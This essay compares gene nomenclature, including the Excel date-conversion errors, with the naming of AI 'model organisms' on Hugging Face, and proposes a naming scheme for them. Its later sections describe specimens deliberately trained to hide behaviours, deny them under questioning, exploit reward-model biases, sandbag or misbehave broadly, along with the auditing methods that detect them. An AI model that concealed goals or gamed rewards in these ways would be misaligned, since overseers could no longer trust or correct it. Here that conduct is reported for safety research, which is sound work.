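The best argument for renaming comes from medicine. Researchers often name a human gene after its fly counterpart, and doctors may then have to use the name with patients. A newsletter's *News & Views item* (2006) describes how Mark Ludman, a medical geneticist in Canada, and several colleagues appealed to the human gene committee. Ludman had studied a skeletal defect caused by a faulty human version of *lunatic fringe*. By 2006 the committee had dropped the ten names it judged most offensive, according to The Last Word on Nothing, a blog by science writers. It has since changed *DOPEY1* and *DOPEY2* to *DOP1A* and *DOP1B*.

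A committee can't prevent every such problem when it first approves a name. *The importance of being the HGNC*, a 2022 account of the human gene committee's work, points out that a term may seem harmless until researchers discover the gene's role in a particular condition.

The medical argument applies less directly to fly names, which patients rarely see. The main reasons to change those names are that students and researchers have to say and write them, and that keeping them in the database can look like approval.

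One argument for keeping the old names is that they are easier to remember. BiteSize Bio, a website for laboratory scientists, makes this point about fly genes named after a physical trait. A student who hears that flies with a *dunce* mutation learn poorly will probably remember the gene's name, but would have to memorise "phosphodiesterase 4".

A more serious objection is that renaming makes names less stable. Writing about species names, Jiménez-Mejías, Manzano and colleagues (2024) argue that a universal naming system is valuable because it allows unambiguous communication, and that bulk revision of "inappropriate" names threatens this. The fly committee's proposals are hardly a bulk revision, since they cover 42 genes, most of them extinct. FlyBase lists thousands of genes that its curators have renamed for other reasons. Each current gene also has a number that connects its old and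 new names. The objection has more force against renaming *gypsy*, because no single database covers all the species that have it.

### Genes that turned into dates

Microsoft Excel automatically converts entries that look like dates into dates. It changes *SEPT2*, the symbol for the human gene septin 2, to 2-Sep, and *MARCH1* to 1-Mar. It gives no warning, and a researcher with a list of 20,000 genes is unlikely to notice. Researchers described the problem in 2004, but it continued.

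Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, measured how common gene name errors were. They wrote a program to search the Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. If at least five of the first 20 entries in a column were gene symbols, the program treated the column as a gene list and searched the rest for dates and similar errors. The researchers then opened every suspect file to check. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6%) had errors. Even in *BMC Bioinformatics*, the journal that had published the 2004 warning, the figure was 13.8%.

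The 2016 paper attracted a lot of attention, but Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) found in *Gene name errors* that authors had not become more careful. Of 11,117 genomics papers from 2014 to 2020 with gene lists in Excel, 3,436 (30.9%) had errors. The yearly figure stayed between 28.1% and 32.9%, with no clear trend.

The 30.9% does not mean that the problem had grown since the earlier survey, because Abeysooriya and colleagues searched a much wider range of journals and their program also caught a type of error that the earlier one had missed. Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so *SEPT2* can become 2 September 2016 and then, if someone reformats the column, 42615. Of the affected files that they classified, 15.7% had this type of error. Leaving these out would lower the overall rate only to about 26%, so the choice of journals probably explains part of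 the increase as well.

These errors may rarely affect a paper's conclusions, as some scientists argue, but a missing gene can matter to other researchers who reuse the lists.

### The human gene committee's response

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves names for human genes, changed the symbols, 27 in all. *Genenames.org*, a 2021 description of its databases, explains that the problem was too widespread to solve by advising people to change their Excel settings. The committee consulted researchers who published on the genes, and it announced its approach in its 2020 guidelines.

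| Old symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|
| *SEPT1* and the other septins | *SEPTIN1* and so on |
| *MARCH1* and related genes | *MARCHF1* and so on |
| *MARC1* and *MARC2* | *MTARC1* and *MTARC2* |
| *DEC1* | *DELEC1* |

The new symbols are close enough to the old ones for a specialist to recognise. Mouse and rat geneticists made matching changes, but Abeysooriya and colleagues found that geneticists working on other species had not. They counted 1,544 gene names that Excel would still convert, across 104 species and other groups. Errors affected 23.4% of the fly papers in their survey and 25.0% of the worm papers. Worm symbols are at particular risk because their format of three letters, a hyphen and a number can look like a date. In one paper, a spreadsheet apparently treated the protein name jun-1 as "June minus one" and turned it into 31 May.

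No committee could avoid every gene symbol that Excel might convert to a date, because Excel also recognises months in other languages. *AGO2* can become 2 August on a computer set to Spanish or Italian, and *TAMM41* can become a date in January on one set to Finnish.

In 2023 Microsoft added a setting to Excel that lets users turn off the automatic conversion. The setting deals with the cause and protects gene names in every species. But the conversion stays on by default, so the setting helps only people who know about the problem, and they were already the least likely to make the mistake.

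It is not clear whether errors have become less common. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing damaged lists, reports a check of files published in June 2022, about two years after the new symbols came out. Of 81 files with gene symbols, 28 (34.6%) had date errors. In the 2014–2020 survey, about 21% of files with gene lists had errors. These figures are hard to compare because the later sample is small and its researchers chose journals with the help of Ziemann's online tracker of affected journals. The check also came before the new Excel setting, and it may have come too early to show the effect of the new symbols, which Abeysooriya and colleagues expected to take months or years to reach publications.

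Renaming the genes was still reasonable. The committee could change the symbols but not Excel, and by 2020 sixteen years had passed since the first warning. Only 27 genes were involved, and the researchers who worked on them agreed to the change.

### Who has to agree

In both episodes a central body proposed the new names, but their success depends on whether the people who work on the genes use them. If those people keep writing *dnc*, newcomers will have to learn two names instead of one.

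FlyBase's committee reported that fly researchers are generally open to a new name "when all the relevant researchers agree". Taken literally, this would let one laboratory block any change. The human gene committee consults users of a symbol "as widely as practical" about whether a change is necessary and what the new symbol should be. This seems the better rule, because the committee learns of practical objections without giving anyone a veto.

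A vote by a representative body is a poor substitute for asking the specialists. The Fly Board has elected members from each region of North America and from other parts of the world, but only 406 people voted in its 2024 election, although the field has about 2,000 laboratories. The board approved the report on gene names and the previous year's minutes in the same show of hands. FlyBase has sensibly worked with community members to carry out the changes.

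People who work on other species may also have to accept a new name. Mouse and rat geneticists had to adopt the new septin symbols to keep the names matching across species, and renaming *gypsy* would need agreement from a much larger group. The fly committee left individuals free to use any name they prefer in talks and papers, as long as they make clear which gene they mean, so people who object to *gypsy* can stop using it without waiting for everyone else.

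### What happens to old papers

The old name remains in thousands of published papers, so the database must keep it as a synonym. It also helps not to reuse the old name for a different gene, because reuse makes older papers ambiguous, as happened with the worm gene name *ref-1*.

Synonyms can't restore a gene name that a spreadsheet has already lost. Ziemann and colleagues found 987 damaged files, 166 of which had no other information, such as a database number or genome position, to identify the original genes. "Mar-01" could have been either *MARC1* or *MARCH1*, so the Gene Updater tool could not repair files with this entry unless they also had another identifier or a description of the gene. The new symbols, *MTARC1* and *MARCHF1*, prevent this confusion in future lists but don't repair old ones.

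A permanent identifier in the next column would usually solve the problem, but identifiers need a safe format too. Excel reads 2310009E13, an identifier from the Japanese institute RIKEN, as a number in scientific notation and shortens it to 2.31E+13, losing most of the digits. An identifier such as WBGene00006750 is safe because it starts with letters that can't be part of a number. Checksums usually mix digits with the letters *a* to *f*, so if someone shortened an AI model's checksum to a few characters, it could contain only digits and an *e*, and Excel could misread it in the same way.

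### When to keep a bad name

The human gene committee (HGNC) has become more reluctant to change names as doctors have come to rely on them. It reported in its *Autumn newsletter 2024* (2024) that it had marked 3,520 symbols as stable, and that it tries to keep the symbols of clinically relevant genes unchanged. It had changed only one symbol that year as part of this work, from *BVES* to *POPDC1*, which researchers were already using.

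The committee will still consider replacing a misleading name. It changed *IGJ*, which dated from 1988, to *JCHAIN* because the old symbol suggested that the gene encodes an immunoglobulin (an antibody protein). The gene actually encodes a small protein that links immunoglobulins together. But a misleading name does not always cause trouble, as fly geneticists' long use of *white* shows.

A bad name is worth changing if it keeps causing harm that users can't easily avoid. The date errors met this standard, since Excel damaged the lists without warning. Names that distress patients meet it too, because patients have no say in what a gene is called. If a name is merely old-fashioned or slightly inaccurate, adding a note to the database is usually less disruptive than changing the name, especially if hundreds of papers already use it.

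The disruption also depends on how much of the name has to change. FlyBase changed the full name of *Kr* but kept the symbol, so the genotypes of the 655 stocks it lists for the gene did not need rewriting. For *dunce*, which has 229 stocks and 75 alleles from mutations and insertions, FlyBase changed the symbol as well. Fly researchers will therefore need to know both *dnc* and *Pde4* to read the older papers on learning and memory.

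## How misaligned AI models are named now

No committee or curator approves the names of misaligned AI models. Their makers usually upload them to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, under whatever names they like. Some names include most of the training recipe, while others omit even the base model.

### The AuditBench collection

Researchers use AuditBench to test methods for finding what is wrong with a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 hidden behaviours and four specimens for each, 56 in all. The base model is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

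The four specimens differ in how the researchers trained them. For each specimen, they first trained an adapter on either 6,000 chat transcripts, half of them showing an assistant with the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents about a fictional AI model, PRISM-4, that has the behaviour. They then trained a second adapter to stop the model from confessing. For two specimens, they trained this adapter only on answers with the confessions edited out. For the other two, they used a method called KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. They then added the two adapters together.

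The training recipe affected how easily an investigator could find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate every model with a range of tools. On average, the agent identified the behaviour 51.3% of the time in models trained on documents without KTO, but only 22.2% of the time in models trained on transcripts with KTO. A result for "the AuditBench flattery model" is therefore hard to interpret, because four models fit that description.

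The names on Hugging Face are more specific than that. Each model has a repository, or folder for its files, such as auditing-agents' *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep*.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| auditing-agents | The account that owns the repository |
| llama_70b | The base model is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters |
| synth_docs_only | The first stage of training used invented documents, not transcripts |
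| increasing_pep | The model becomes much more peppy as a conversation goes on |

The name omits the version of Llama, although more than one version has 70 billion parameters. It also omits PRISM-4, the identity that Sheshadri and colleagues give their models through an instruction when they run them. They report that training on the documents produces the behaviour when the model has been told to act as PRISM-4. A researcher who loads the same files without the instruction may see different behaviour.

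Other names in the collection include the second stage, as in `qwen_32b_transcripts_only_then_redteam_low_defer_to_users`. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Here "redteam_low" presumably means the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession, but a reader would have to check the code or ask the makers to be sure.

It is also hard to tell which models belong to AuditBench. In June 2026 the auditing-agents account had 154 models. Some of the extra models are specimens without the second stage of training. A user's write-up, *nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b*, counts these as a third setting, which brings the number of Llama models to 84. Other extra models have a different base model, and at least one has a behaviour, `research_sandbagging`, that is not among the paper's 14. None of the ten names on the account's front page contains the word "AuditBench".

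The paper gives Qwen 3 14B as the second base model on which the researchers repeated their training, but the release post by Sheshadri and colleagues and the repository names give Qwen3-32B. Other researchers have tested 14B versions, so both sets probably exist. If so, "the Qwen version" of an AuditBench specimen could mean either the 14B or the 32B model.

A similar specimen, under another account, is named *introspection-auditing/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-secret-loyalty* (2026). This name is more informative than AuditBench's own names because it gives the exact base model, the fictional identity, the training method and the behaviour. But the model's description has "More Information Needed" in place of the developer and the training details. The model could be a copy of an AuditBench specimen, an early version of one or an independent rebuild.

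### Specimens of emergent misalignment

Some specimens behave in ways they were not directly trained to. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, also gives harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues released datasets for producing this effect with their 2025 paper *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, and others have since used them to make specimens.

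One newer suite contains matched pairs of models. In *em-bad_medical-narrow* and *em-bad_medical-broad*, cds-jb describes two adapters for Qwen3-14B, trained on the same 7,049 examples of bad medical advice with the same settings. They differ only in that the narrow model was also penalized during training for departing from the base model's answers to general questions. The maker then asked each model eight health questions and eight general ones, 50 times each, and had another AI model judge the answers.

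| Model | Misaligned answers to health questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| em-bad_medical-narrow | 32.2% | 3.8% |
| em-bad_medical-broad | 43.5% | 23.8% |

The matching names make it easy to find the control for either model. But the "em" in the narrow model's name stands for emergent misalignment, which its training was meant to prevent. "Narrow" is only approximately true, since the model still gives some misaligned answers to general questions. It also gives fewer misaligned answers to health questions than the other model, so the two differ in how strongly they misbehave as well as how widely.

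The names don't include the base model. Both *cds-jb* and *em-risky_financial-broad*, a model trained on harmful financial advice, have Qwen3-14B as their base. If the maker repeated the work with another base model, the names would need an extra part to tell the versions apart.

The missing details are in the model card, the description that accompanies a model on Hugging Face. Of everything in the collections, these cards are the closest to a mouse database record. Each card lists the base model, the training settings, the measured behaviour and the exact command that runs the training script, and links to the other model in the pair.

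The repository does not include the training examples, so a reader still cannot retrain either model from it alone. Turner and colleagues protect their data with a password to deter automated collection, so cds-jb sends readers to the original release. Less sensitive data can stay with the model. For example, the repository for *spillover raw garlic antibiotic* contains all 48 invented documents used to train that specimen.

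Another model trained on the medical data has a much fuller name, *Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-es-em-bad-medical-advice-epoch-2*. It gives the exact base model, the data and the stage of training at which the maker saved this copy. The letters "es" stand for evolution strategies, a training method that makes random changes to a model's weights and favours the changes that score well. A newcomer could easily think they mean the model speaks Spanish.

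AlignmentResearch, another Hugging Face account, also puts many details into its model names, but not always in the same order. One name ends in `15_epochs_merged_v1` and another in `12_epochs_v1_merged`. A person can read both, but a program that looks for the version number in a fixed place will misread one of them. The names begin with an unexplained "hr", so an outsider cannot tell what the models were for.

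| Repository name, without the owner | Base model | Training | Behaviour | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep` | Family and size | Type of data | Yes | No |
| `em-bad_medical-narrow` | No | Subject of the data | How far it spreads | No |
| `Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-es-em-bad-medical-advice-epoch-2` | In full | Method and data | Intended effect | Stage of training |
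| `hr_hand_crafted_Llama-3.3-70B_medium_parity_15_epochs_merged_v1` | Nearly in full | Length | Unclear | v1 |

To understand the names of misaligned AI models, readers have to work out each maker's habits separately, whereas a geneticist who has learned one set of rules can read an unfamiliar worm or mouse name.

### What Hugging Face adds

Hugging Face puts the owner's account name before the repository name, so two owners can use the same repository name without a clash. The account name partly serves as a laboratory code. But the register of mouse codes lists an organisation and usually an investigator for each code, while a Hugging Face account can be little more than a username, like `cds-jb`. The AuditBench account does not describe its owners' interests, and it is named after a project. The mouse committee would not accept a project name as a laboratory code. Wang and colleagues similarly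 released specimens with demographic biases in medical reasoning under an account named after their training method, `multi-objective-mo`.

Owners can replace a model's files without changing its name. This probably happened to the peppy AuditBench specimen. In September 2025, the model card in its auditing-agents repository was about a month old, but the adapter's weights and settings were four days old. Anyone who downloaded the model when the card first appeared probably got different weights from someone who downloaded it a month later.

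A commit hash can distinguish the two versions. Hugging Face records every change to a repository as a commit and gives each commit a hash, a code computed from the files and their history. The latest of the six commits to this repository was 19271f7 (shortened). Giving the hash with the name in a paper identifies exactly which files the researchers used.

The hash changes whenever the owner changes any file in the repository, even if the weights stay the same. Commit 19271f7, for instance, updated the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model to read. Two papers could therefore cite different hashes for the same weights. A checksum of the weights file alone would avoid this problem, but it would not reflect changes to the tokenizer that might affect the model's answers.

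Researchers can also easily leave out the hash. The loading instructions on the cds-jb cards use only the repository's name, so anyone who follows them gets the latest version. The instructions also identify the base model, `Qwen/Qwen3-14B`, only by name. A full record would need one hash for the adapter and another for the base model.

A hash is no help if the owner deletes the repository, and renaming the repository can make the model harder to find from an old paper. Owners can ask Hugging Face for a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier that journals use for papers, but neither model card for the medical pair lists one.

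None of these identifiers shows that one specimen is a rebuild of another unless its maker says so. In December 2025 Anthropic released a rebuild of a specimen that four teams had investigated earlier that year. Both versions learned to exploit biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. Anthropic made the rebuild from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and describes it as a replication of the earlier model organism. A mouse geneticist would call it a new allele in a new strain.

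### A correction without a new name

Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain some of the AuditBench models after finding a fault. They searched 11,060 records of their agent's investigations for misbehaviour they had not planned. In 20.3% of the records, the model under investigation finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message as well. Almost all of these cases came from models trained with KTO.

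A mistake in the training data caused the fault. On average, 11.2% of the KTO examples trained the model to imitate a user's message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained all the affected specimens and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the fault had appeared in 66.3% of responses to a set of test questions. After retraining, only 0.6% of responses were flagged, and those were false alarms.

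"AuditBench's KTO models" can therefore mean the models from before or after the correction. The names on the account's front page have no version numbers to distinguish them. The agent's success rate without special tools is about 37% in the March 2026 release post and 35.5% in the corrected paper. The difference may come from the retraining, but a reader cannot tell from the collection's name that the two figures may refer to different models. Under the worm rules, a rebuilt strain would have had a new number.

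### Side effects of training

The extra user messages were an accident, but ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model in unintended ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports two to three weeks of tests on three collections: AuditBench, models of emergent misalignment, and models trained to play characters such as a poetic or a loving assistant. The researchers compared these models with their base models on general knowledge, following instructions, refusing harmless requests, predicting ordinary web text, and having coherent preferences.

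No specimen came close to its base model on every test. Most did well on general knowledge, the test developers are most likely to run, but nearly all had less coherent preferences than their base models and were considerably worse at following instructions.

Arcadia's researchers also found that AuditBench models sometimes brought up their training documents for no reason. They collected 18,584 responses from the Qwen 14B specimens trained on invented documents, without telling the models that they were PRISM-4. Of these responses, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery specimen cited PRISM-4's habit of offering personalized praise. Of 300 sampled responses that mentioned the fictional names, 41% had no connection with the question, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour. This is roughly 3%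 of all responses, so an investigator could discover the hidden behaviour by asking enough unrelated questions.

Commenters disputed the word "fried". Arcadia had found that an AuditBench specimen that defers to users often failed to reason properly before answering. Its rate of correctly formatted reasoning fell from 100% to 56%. An AuditBench developer replied that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning and had barely used the Qwen versions. That training probably explains the broken reasoning, but not why the models mention PRISM-4.

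Another commenter thought that only the preference test might point to a real problem. They expected a model trained to be poetic or to flatter people to follow precise instructions less well, and they considered predicting web text a poor test of a model trained for conversation. They thought the results matter for specimens used to test auditing methods, but not for extreme characters or emergent misalignment.

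Sheshadri and colleagues' own checks also suggest that the general damage is limited. Three of their retrained specimens kept 95.4% of the base model's performance on four tests of following instructions, though they sometimes invented facts or went off topic. The evidence that specimens leak their training documents is stronger than the evidence that they are broadly damaged. Another research team reported in the comments that it had found similar leaks in many public specimens outside AuditBench. It had also built a tool that searches for responses to which the specimen assigns a much higher probability than a normal model does. An agent with this tool identified AuditBench behaviours 73% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% for the best tool in the AuditBench paper.

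Leaks like these make a specimen easier to investigate, but other side effects can make it harder. Wang and colleagues examined 19 specimens with harmless quirks using the logit lens, which reads a model's developing predictions from its inner layers. The method revealed more about the quirk in specimens that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Two specimens with the same false belief about baking cakes each showed it in about 71% of tests, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. The training recipe could have affected both how much knowledge a specimen kept and how much the method revealed, so the damage may not have hidden the quirks. Even so, an auditing method's score may depend on side effects that aren't in the specimen's name.

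Makers have rarely measured these effects. Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier papers on specimens. All eleven reported how often the models showed the intended behaviour, but only four fully reported general knowledge, and none fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation. The review lists AuditBench as checking only the intended behaviour, although the current AuditBench paper also includes tests of how well models follow instructions.

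### Disagreement about what counts as a specimen

Researchers also disagree about which models should be called "model organisms". In *Three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward classifies AuditBench as a worst-case model organism, meaning one designed to be hard for safety techniques, and emergent misalignment as a natural one.

One commenter proposed adding models that lack a stage of normal training, such as "helpful-only" models, which have learned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. The commenter compared these to knockouts, animals in which researchers have disabled a gene. Someone replied that they were natural specimens, since researchers use them to study how training works. Another commenter suggested a separate type for models that researchers train to have a dangerous ability so they can find out how difficult that is.

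Some researchers would reserve "model organism" for models that have been through a training process that a company uses or might plausibly use. This usage is closer to the biological meaning. They would call a model with a deliberately installed behaviour a "trait model" or "pathology model", so the AuditBench models and the sleeper agents would not qualify as model organisms.

The disagreement arises partly because studies start from different points. Researchers who leave out a stage of training start with a known cause and look for its effects, so they would naturally name the model after the missing stage. Researchers who want a secretly loyal model start with that trait, try different ways of producing it, and name the model after it. The medical pair fits both descriptions because its maker wanted two particular patterns of misbehaviour and produced them by adding or omitting one penalty.

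A model's type can also change as people learn more about it. One critic of Ward's scheme objected to merely hoping that a worst-case specimen is harder than a real case, and argued that specimens can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. Ward answered that researchers need good reasons to think the specimen is harder. The leaks are a reason to doubt that AuditBench's specimens are harder, since a future model that hides its aims would not have learned them from documents about PRISM-4.

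The term "model organism" may also trigger safety filters. A commenter had heard that it triggers the one on Anthropic's Claude Fable, presumably because the phrase sounds like biology.

All these proposals sort specimens into kinds. Nobody seems to have proposed a way to name individual specimens yet, or a central register of them. The closest equivalents come from individual makers. For example, cds-jb links each medical specimen to a shared repository with the training pipeline, the measurements and a report on whether the pair is properly matched, but the repository covers only cds-jb's own suite.

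## Which naming features AI specimens would need

Mouse, worm and fly geneticists face similar naming problems and have settled them differently.

| | Mouse | Worm | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides a gene's name | Database curators, under a committee's rules | Database curators | Normally the first peer-reviewed paper |
| Who numbers new mutations | Each laboratory | Each laboratory | Each laboratory |
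| Maker in the name | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Descent in the name | Host and donor strains | No, but a genotype lists differences from the strain N2 | No, except in revertants |
| Derivative of an allele | A decimal, as in *tm1.1* | A new number, sometimes with the parent after an asterisk | A new symbol |
| Can names change? | Yes, with old symbols kept as allele names or synonyms | Genes' names can, but mutations' names can't | Yes, with old names kept as synonyms |

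AI researchers could borrow naming rules from all three, but every rule adds work, so a rule is worth having only if it prevents a mistake that readers of AI papers are likely to make.

### A permanent number and a hash

A hash of a weights file would show if an owner had replaced the weights without changing the name, as may have happened to the peppy AuditBench specimen from auditing-agents. Hashes are easy to compute, but they are not enough on their own. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash, and a reader cannot tell from two hashes that one model is a correction of the other.

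A specimen therefore also needs an identifier with no meaning of its own, like WBGene00006750, that points to a record listing the hashes of its files. The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice already combines a name with an identifier when a cell makes several different RNA copies from one gene. In *Mttp_EU553486*, *Mttp* is the gene and EU553486 is the database number of one exact sequence.

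DOI policies offer some guidance on what to do when an object changes. Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* allows a new DOI for a new revision, and the old one then becomes outdated. DataCite, an organisation that registers DOIs, gives looser advice. Its *Versioning* recommends a new, linked DOI for a major change but allows owners to keep the old one after a minor change. Owners decide which changes are major.

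That leaves the owner of a specimen too much discretion. A team that retrains a model to fix a fault could reasonably call the change minor, and papers from before and after the fix would cite the same DOI for two different sets of weights. Any change to the weights should count as major. *Citable versioning*, part of The Turing Way's handbook on research practice, describes a useful addition: one DOI for the work as a whole and a separate one for each version. A paper could cite the general DOI when it mentions a specimen in passing and a version's DOI when it reports a result.

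The number should contain no words. Zenodo, a research archive, has put "zenodo" in its DOIs since 2013. OpenAIRE, a European open-science organisation, concedes that this is not ideal because words may become outdated, but says Zenodo did not want to change an existing practice. A permanent number also doesn't ensure that the name beside it is informative, since one model on a Hugging Face list of DOIs is called "test".

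Permanent identifiers can also make a specimen harder to withdraw. DataCite's *DOI Persistence* states that nobody can delete a DOI. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Delete a repository with DOI*, a user who had generated a DOI by accident learned that only the company's staff could remove the repository. The maker of a harmful specimen may need to take its files down quickly, so a register should keep the record permanently but let the maker remove the files.

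### The maker and the base model

A maker's code would distinguish a specimen from other people's rebuilds of it, which a label like "the sleeper agent" does not. Hugging Face account names already serve much of this purpose, but auditing-agents is the name of a project, so a reader can't be sure who made a particular model. Registering a code for each person or team would solve this, and each maker would need to submit only one short application. Anyone can also upload a copy of someone else's model. A digital signature would help with this, because readers could check that a file came from the holder of the code.

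Recording the base model prevents researchers from comparing a specimen with the wrong control. Hugging Face's `base_model` field records this and lets readers find all the models with a given base. The examples in Hugging Face's *Model Cards* give the base model's name but not its revision, even though its developer can replace the files.

The exact revision matters for some methods of finding hidden behaviours. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests one of these on AuditBench. Its researchers take the difference between a specimen's weights and its base model's, and keep only the strongest pattern in that difference, which they find contains much of the implanted behaviour. Someone who subtracts the wrong weights gets

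*W*<sub>specimen</sub> − *W*<sub>wrong</sub> = (*W*<sub>specimen</sub> − *W*<sub>base</sub>) + (*W*<sub>base</sub> − *W*<sub>wrong</sub>)

The last term is unrelated to the implanted behaviour. If it is large enough, it will produce the strongest pattern, and the method will find that pattern instead of the behaviour.

To identify the base model, a name needs only an abbreviation, and the revision can go in the record. Someone has to maintain the list of abbreviations and make each one specific enough, since `llama_70b` fits more than one model, just as B6 fits more than one substrain. The name can leave out ancestors before the immediate parent, because a reader can look up the parent's ancestry separately.

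### How the specimen was made

The mouse prefixes *tm*, *em*, Gt and Tg indicate how researchers made a change, so readers know which side effects to check for, such as accidental damage to another gene. For AI specimens, the most useful distinction at present may be between training on documents that describe a behaviour and training on transcripts that demonstrate it. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigating agent found hidden behaviours more easily in the specimens trained on documents. A reader who knew only that both kinds were "AuditBench models" could easily attribute a success to a new auditing tool when it was due to the training.

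The drawback of prefixes based on method is that methods overlap. The mouse committee had to rule that an allele made with CRISPR is always *em*, although researchers choose the site of the change just as they do for *tm*. AI researchers would need a similar ruling for a specimen trained on both documents and transcripts, and their methods change faster than geneticists' do. The list of prefixes should therefore be short, and most details should stay in the record. For example, the two medical specimens made by cds-jb would have the same prefix because they differ only in one training penalty.

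The official name should not describe the specimen's behaviour. The word "Broad" in one medical specimen's name is based on a measurement. The maker counted an answer as misaligned if another AI model scored it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and a different threshold would give a different figure. Labels for the type of specimen are even less stable, as the comments on *Three types of model organism* showed.

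But a name that doesn't describe the specimen's behaviour is hard to remember. The best compromise comes from worm geneticists, who put an optional description in square brackets after a name that is complete without it. An author could add "[flattery]" after a specimen's name, and later correct or omit it without renaming the specimen.

### Derivatives and rebuilds

When researchers find a fault in a specimen, everyone who has trained it further needs to know. Hugging Face already records some of the ancestry needed to trace those people. It recognises four relations between a model and its base (adapter, merge, quantized and finetune) and usually infers which one applies, so the maker has little to do.

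The worm asterisk suits AI better than the mouse decimal. Anyone can download a public model and modify it, so two strangers could both call their versions 1.1. With the asterisk, each uses a number from their own series and adds the parent's name. The name should include only one parent, however long the line of descent. FlyBase follows a similar rule for mobile DNA. When a *jockey* element landed in the mutant allele *ct<sup>MR2</sup>*, which already contained a *gypsy* element, the new allele's name, *jockey{}ct<sup>MRpD</sup>*, included only the new insertion.

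Makers have to record a specimen's descent during training, because the finished file may not show it. Anthropic trained its rebuilt specimen in stages, adding a new adapter at each stage and leaving the earlier ones unchanged, then summed all the adapters at the end. Someone who has only the sum cannot work out what each stage contributed.

None of Hugging Face's four relations covers a rebuild, because a rebuild copies the recipe but not the weights. The record would need a separate field for rebuilds. Without it, readers may mistake a rebuild for the original or fail to notice that the two specimens are related.

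### Old names and faulty specimens

Makers rename and correct their models, so a record should list former names and common nicknames to keep readers from mistaking one specimen for two. This feature would probably take the most work to maintain, because someone has to read papers to find out what people call each model, as FlyBase's curators do for genes.

Retiring a specimen is easier. Hugging Face lets an owner link an old model to its replacement, and if that replacement has also been replaced, the old page links to the newest version. But someone trying to repeat an old experiment needs to find the version used in the paper. Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions* explains that earlier versions remain in a repository's history. By convention, though, each repository should hold one checkpoint, and a checkpoint trained on different data should have a new repository. If makers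 followed this convention whenever they corrected their training data, the faulty and corrected specimens would have different names. The faulty one should stay in the register with a warning, and nobody should reuse its name.

### One adapter in five forms

The names in this example follow a scheme invented for illustration. Each name begins with an abbreviation for the base model, either L70 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct or Q14 for Qwen 3 14B. This is followed by a prefix (*sd* for training on synthetic, or invented, documents and *qt* for quantised), a serial number and a maker's code. The maker codes are also invented, with "Shes" for Sheshadri's team and "Xyz" for another laboratory. Each maker uses a single series of numbers, as worm laboratories do.

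The published adapter is `llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep`, as it stood at commit 19271f7.

| Form | Illustrative name | New name? | Supporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published adapter | `L70-sd1Shes` | Yes | Mouse and worm: a new change gets a number and its maker's code |
| Adapter merged into its base model | `L70-sd1Shes` | No, only a new hash | Worm: a mutation keeps its name when it moves to another strain |
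| Quantised copy by another laboratory | `L70-qt1Xyz*sd1Shes` | Yes | Worm: a derivative gets its own number and can name its parent |
| Retraining with a new random seed | `L70-sd2Shes` | Yes | Worm and mouse: a re-created mutation gets a new name |
| Same recipe on another base model | `Q14-sd3Shes` | Yes | Mouse: a strain's name includes its background |

Merging an adapter means adding its changes to the base model's weights and saving the result as one complete model. The file grows from 3.31 gigabytes to about 140 (70 billion weights at two bytes each), but if the adapter is merged at full strength, the model should behave as before, apart from small rounding differences. It should therefore keep its name, because a new one would make people think there were two specimens. A model merged at half strength would behave differently and need its own name.

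Quantising means storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory, often one byte instead of two. It changes the base model's weights as well as the specimen's, and could weaken a subtle behaviour. Hugging Face suggests putting quantised copies in a separate repository, linked to the original, and documenting any differences in performance. Companies that run models for customers don't always make the distinction so clear. Featherless, for example, runs a specimen by myyycroft (2026) in an 8-bit format but lists it under the maker's unchanged name, *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-es-em-bad-medical-advice-epoch-2-deberta-nli-reward*. That name has 71 characters but doesn't include the 8-bit format, which a customer of Featherless would need to add.

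A quantised copy should get its own name even if nobody has found a difference in its behaviour. Under the mouse rules for substrains, a new colony likewise gets a new code because it may diverge, before anyone has tested whether it has done so.

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. Retraining with the same recipe but a new seed produces different weights. WormBase's *Revised Nomenclature* recommends a new name even when a laboratory deliberately re-creates an existing mutation. The mouse rules also cover cases where one laboratory makes the same strain twice. In the committee's strain guidelines, C.B10-*H2<sup>b</sup>*/1Sn and C.B10-*H2<sup>b</sup>*/2Sn have the same host, donor, allele and maker, and differ only in line number.

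The new name may prove unnecessary, since shuffling the training data made little difference in the one test Szablewski and colleagues ran. But researchers can treat `sd1Shes` and `sd2Shes` as equivalent if a comparison supports it, whereas they could not separate results already published under a single name.

Likewise, if the published adapter's weights changed between the first upload and commit 19271f7, the earlier version needs its own number.

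### When the weights are only part of the specimen
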